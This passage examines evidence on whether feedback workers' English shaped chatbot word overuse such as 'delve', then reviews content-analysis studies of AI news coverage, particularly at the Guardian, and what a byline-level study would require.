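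| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat model. The two models share an architecture, so the later training probably caused this difference. The comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of fine-tuning on sample dialogues, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other typical features of ChatGPT's prose. The gap between human and ChatGPT abstracts almost disappeared in the chat version of Llama 3, with values of 1.174 and 1.165 respectively.

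Juzek and Ward also ran an online study in which 201 participants in India chose between pairs of abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference. But they tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve", and the researchers suspected that some had already learned to associate the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward avoided that problem in the second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first had two versions of Llama 3.2, from before and after feedback training, continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts. They scored each word by how much more often the later version used it. They then generated thousands of abstracts, discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words, and chose 30 pairs that matched in subject and length but differed greatly in total score.

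Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more of the high-scoring words 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward argue that even this slight preference can become conspicuous when training applies it at scale.

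The result is less certain than the main test suggests. That test treated the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second model allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance is for a comparison with zero, not with an even split, which is the relevant comparison. The published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, wide enough to include 50 per cent. The experiment therefore supports the idea that feedback workers favour these words, but does not establish it.

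The experiment provides very little evidence about dialect because it had no comparison group of British or American participants, who might have shown the same preference. It also could not test "delve", which the researchers had removed. Juzek and Ward leave the question open and offer other explanations. Feedback workers tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Workers in a hurry may also treat an impressive word as a sign of a good answer. The experiment could not reproduce that pressure well, since it paid $15 an hour, and real feedback workers may earn less than $2, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Juzek told the institute that "causality is really hard to show".

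### Later tests of the dialect claim

Chooi found a cleverer way to test for Nigerian influence. Scale AI, which supplies feedback workers to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Meta used the platform, which Chooi thinks highly likely, Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same prompts. He compared the frequencies of two-word sequences in their answers with those in Nigerian and American texts, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Each version's score was its distance from American English minus its distance from Nigerian English, so a higher score meant a more Nigerian style. The base models scored about the same. Chat training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian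 English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2's chat version also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to do.

This is the best evidence so far that feedback workers can pass on their style, and it makes Hern's general idea more credible than it was in 2024. Chooi acknowledges two weaknesses. Meta may have changed other parts of the training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as dialect.

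The results for "delve" do not support Hern's argument. Chooi counted 7 uses in about 224,000 two-word sequences from Llama 2's chat version, and 12 in about 244,000 from Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.1, which Nigerians probably did not help to train, therefore used the word more often. Chooi points out that use of the word grew slightly faster during Llama 2's training, eightfold compared with sixfold for Llama 3.1, but the eightfold figure starts from a single occurrence, and he draws no conclusion from it.

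The pattern also appears in other languages. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a version of GPT-4.1 continue sentences from news articles and compared the results with what journalists had written. The model overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian English does not obviously explain a pattern found in so many unrelated languages, although a model might carry a preference learned in English into the others. Juzek did not test either possibility.

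### "The final indignity"

Hern ended by arguing that if chatbots write like Africans, then Africans sound like chatbots, which he called "the final indignity". Ugwuanyi objects that the phrase treats sounding African as undesirable in an AI system. A more natural reading is that the indignity falls on the workers, whose own English becomes grounds for suspicion after they helped train the machine for low pay.

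Several Nigerians who answered Graham made the same complaint, saying that lecturers in Britain and America already suspected African students of cheating and would now take an ordinary formal word as proof. Chooi raises a related concern that AI-detection software could wrongly flag people whose English resembles that of the feedback workers. Students could be harmed even if Hern is wrong about where "delve" came from, because a lecturer only has to believe that the word is a sign of ChatGPT.

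## What studies of the coverage found

Researchers use content analysis, the systematic coding or counting of features in a large set of articles, to find patterns in AI coverage that a handful of articles cannot show. At least three such studies include the Guardian, and two of them give separate results for it.

### The charge that industry leads the coverage

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Twelve per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution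 to the problem. The institute's summary does not name the six outlets, so these figures apply to the mainstream British press, not specifically to the Guardian.

Nielsen recalled in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) that industry also supplied 33 per cent of the sources in those articles, almost twice the share from universities. Industry was the largest group but not a majority. A count of sources does not show how reporters treated them, since an article prompted by a product launch can quote the chief executive and still be highly critical.

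The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* covers news mentions of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and in the United States. In each country, ten people received more than 70 per cent of the mentions. Reporters who seek an outside opinion from an academic may therefore be consulting the same few people.

Brennen and Nielsen found that left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics, including discrimination and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. This suggests that the Guardian would focus more on harms than most of its rivals. But the political difference may not have lasted. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI a few years later, according to Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*.

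### The Guardian from 2010 to 2021

Of the studies of the Guardian's coverage, *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) spans the longest period. It uses 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021, with 1,249 from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from The New York Times. Each article mentioned AI at least twice in the text, or once in the title or short description.

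Nguyen and Hekman's program gave a word more weight if it was frequent in one article and rare in the others. It then sorted articles with similar words into 14 groups. They used the top ten words in each group to name its frame, the aspect of the subject that an article emphasises. "Car", "driverless" and "road", for example, indicated autonomous vehicles. Two people classified a random sample of 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program about the frame in 90 per cent of cases.

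The program also searched for words associated with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. The two most common risks appeared much more often in some of the six largest frames than in others.

| Frame | Articles | Mention bias | Mention surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in culture | 691 | 22.4% | 14.5% |
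| AI and research | 564 | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| Automated services and products | 298 | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| AI and governance | 294 | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| AI business and finance | 236 | 30.1% | 23.7% |
| AI technology development | 179 | 11.2% | 12.3% |
| All 14 frames | 3,098 | 30.1% | 24.4% |

Articles about technical progress mentioned these risks least. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that a technology's drawbacks may be hard to foresee before it becomes a product. The number of articles on governance, which mentioned the risks most, grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The search did not distinguish between uses of a word, so an article containing "privacy" counted the same whether it exposed a violation or repeated a company's assurance.

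Business and finance accounts for under 8 per cent of these articles. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent in the British study, because Brennen and Nielsen classified articles by the news that prompted them, while Nguyen and Hekman's program grouped articles by vocabulary. A report on a company's new cancer scanner would be an industry story in the British study and probably a healthcare story in Nguyen and Hekman's.

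Nguyen and Hekman also scored each article's tone, with higher numbers for more favourable language. The Guardian averaged −0.02, compared with −0.15 for The New York Times, 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo. The researchers suggest that the two newspapers' left-leaning politics might make them more critical of technology businesses. The evidence for this is weak, since the Guardian's average is slightly closer to Wired's than to that of The New York Times. Scores for individual Guardian articles also varied much more (with a standard deviation of 1.01) than the four averages did. Coverage in the four outlets combined became more critical over the decade.

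### The year of ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles that mentioned AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with those from the six months after. The 5,846 articles came from 18 free news sites, including the Guardian, the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The researchers used a language program to label the situations described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning, which has a speaker and a topic.

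The share of articles with at least one situation involving danger or a related subject, such as crime or deception, rose from 37.7 per cent in the earlier period to 44.8 per cent in the later one. Two people then read 200 sentences about such situations from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

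The share of articles that included a danger may have risen partly because the later articles mentioned AI a third more often, and so had more chances to include one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because danger also grew as a share of all the situations the program labelled, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

The mix of sites also changed, which is a bigger problem. BuzzFeed published about three times as many AI articles after the release as before it, the Indian sites about ten times as many, and Fox News had published almost none before. If one site mentions danger in 20 per cent of its AI articles and another in 50 per cent, the combined figure rises from 23 to 32 per cent when the second site's share of the sample grows from a tenth to four tenths, even though neither site has changed. Ryazanov and colleagues combined the sites in their results on danger, so the Guardian's own coverage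 may have changed more than the combined figure, less, or in the opposite direction.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) scored 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers over almost the same 12 months for "AI anxiety", which it defines as the unease that comes from presenting AI as an alien force beyond human control. The Guardian had 54 AI headlines in the first half of the period and nearly five times as many in the second. Over the whole year it had the second-highest anxiety score, after the Manchester Evening News. Its score fell by 6.23 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, while the score for all ten papers together rose by 10.59 per cent because the regional papers' scores rose sharply.

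The index combines nine features of a headline. Some concern how it portrays AI, such as whether it presents AI as the actor or mentions a danger. Others concern style, including pronouns, ease of reading and how few people or places the headline names. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the Guardian's high score partly to its worldwide readership, which leads to fewer local names and more headlines written for search engines, and partly to critical opinion pieces by well-known people. A plain, readable headline for an international audience can therefore raise the score without being alarming. The nine features are also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.587, when researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

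### Hype and alarm together

Nielsen concluded in 2024 that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He also wrote that many people in the technology industry have the opposite complaint, that the press is obsessed with killer robots. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls an "AI panic" about human extinction. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies and found that most coverage was positive and focused on economics, and that criticism grew as more people used the technology.

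These findings are compatible, because a company can be the source of an alarming story. In 2019, for example, an industry press release announcing GPT-2 led to headlines about danger. Ryazanov and colleagues similarly found that both warnings and references to executives and political leaders became more common after ChatGPT. Quoting more chief executives on the risks of AI makes a newspaper's coverage both more critical and more dependent on industry, according to different measures.

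The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers, João Magalhães and Rik Smit, did not find systematic hype. Journalists at all three papers treated AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain, and compared the technology with nuclear weapons. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable still served the interests of large technology companies, and that the journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it.

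More recent counts found more positive than negative coverage of AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint covering 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classes 18.3 per cent as positive and 5.1 per cent as negative. Carma, a media-monitoring company, rated 57 per cent of coverage in 2025 as positive and found that chief executives were the most visible commentators, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. British coverage may be gloomier than the global average, since *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI in UK, US, Chinese and Indian newspapers* reports more dystopian accounts in British and American papers than in Chinese and Indian ones. The published summaries of these three studies do not mention the Guardian.

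### One newspaper, many writers

Readers can learn little about the five journalists from the results for the Guardian, partly because of the dates the studies cover. Nguyen and Hekman stopped collecting data in May 2021, three months before Bhuiyan joined the paper and probably four months before Milmo became global technology editor. The two studies of ChatGPT's effect end in May 2023, and Montgomery arrived that September, so none of the three studies covers Montgomery's work there.

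Hern and Sample were at the paper throughout the later years covered by Nguyen and Hekman's study, which names them among the few Guardian writers with more than 20 AI articles each. By comparison, Cade Metz wrote nearly 200 for Wired and The New York Times. Twenty articles would be only 1.6 per cent of the Guardian's total, and 100 would be 8 per cent, so a change in Hern's approach to AI could have barely affected the paper's average even if it was obvious to his regular readers.

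The rest of the total comes from columnists, book and film reviewers, news agencies, and reporters on other desks. The largest frame in the study, robots in culture, has "fiction", "book" and "novel" among its top words. Hannah Jane Parkinson's column about the robot apocalypse would count as much in such a total as Hern's news report on GPT-2. Headlines are even less useful for judging a reporter, because sub-editors usually write them.

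### What a study by byline would need

A researcher would have to start with a full list of AI articles, with each one's author, date, desk and type. This is feasible because Nguyen and Hekman collected authors' names, although Ryazanov and colleagues' data left them out. The researcher would then remove agency copy, decide how to treat shared bylines, and separate news reports from columns and newsletters. Two people working independently could then read each article and record what prompted it, whom the writer quoted and whether anyone challenged the main claim, which a word search cannot do reliably.

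The study would also need articles by the same people about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026) show why in *The Many Morals of AI*, a study of 12 news organisations, none of them British. They used language models to identify each article's lesson and tone. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from China, India and the Middle East to carry a cautionary lesson. However, North American news was more negative in general. An article had an estimated 33.1 per cent chance of being negative if it was about AI and 40.8 per cent if it was about something else. After Piper and Pearman allowed for tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

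That adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison is still important for a reporter like Bhuiyan, who investigates surveillance. Her articles about AI would probably look critical beside Milmo's business reporting even if she had no particular view of the technology. Comparing different journalists' reports on the same event would help to separate the writer's effect on the coverage from the subject's.

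Small samples also make it hard to compare individual reporters. If a reporter had written 25 AI articles and 60 per cent of them began with a company announcement, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 per cent for one reporter and 50 per cent for another, a researcher would need nearly 400 articles from each. Few Guardian journalists are likely to have written that many about AI. Comparing Hern's and Montgomery's editions of TechScape would be more practical, although the news also changed between their periods.

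Bylines don't show which articles an editor commissioned, rewrote or turned down. Sanguinetti notes that research rarely connects AI coverage with its causes inside newsrooms, and cites as an exception a Canadian study by Dandurand and colleagues, who also surveyed the journalists. Researchers doing a similar study at the Guardian could ask reporters where their ideas came from and compare their drafts with the published versions. To study Montgomery, whose job includes assigning stories, they would also need a record of the pitches that never became articles.
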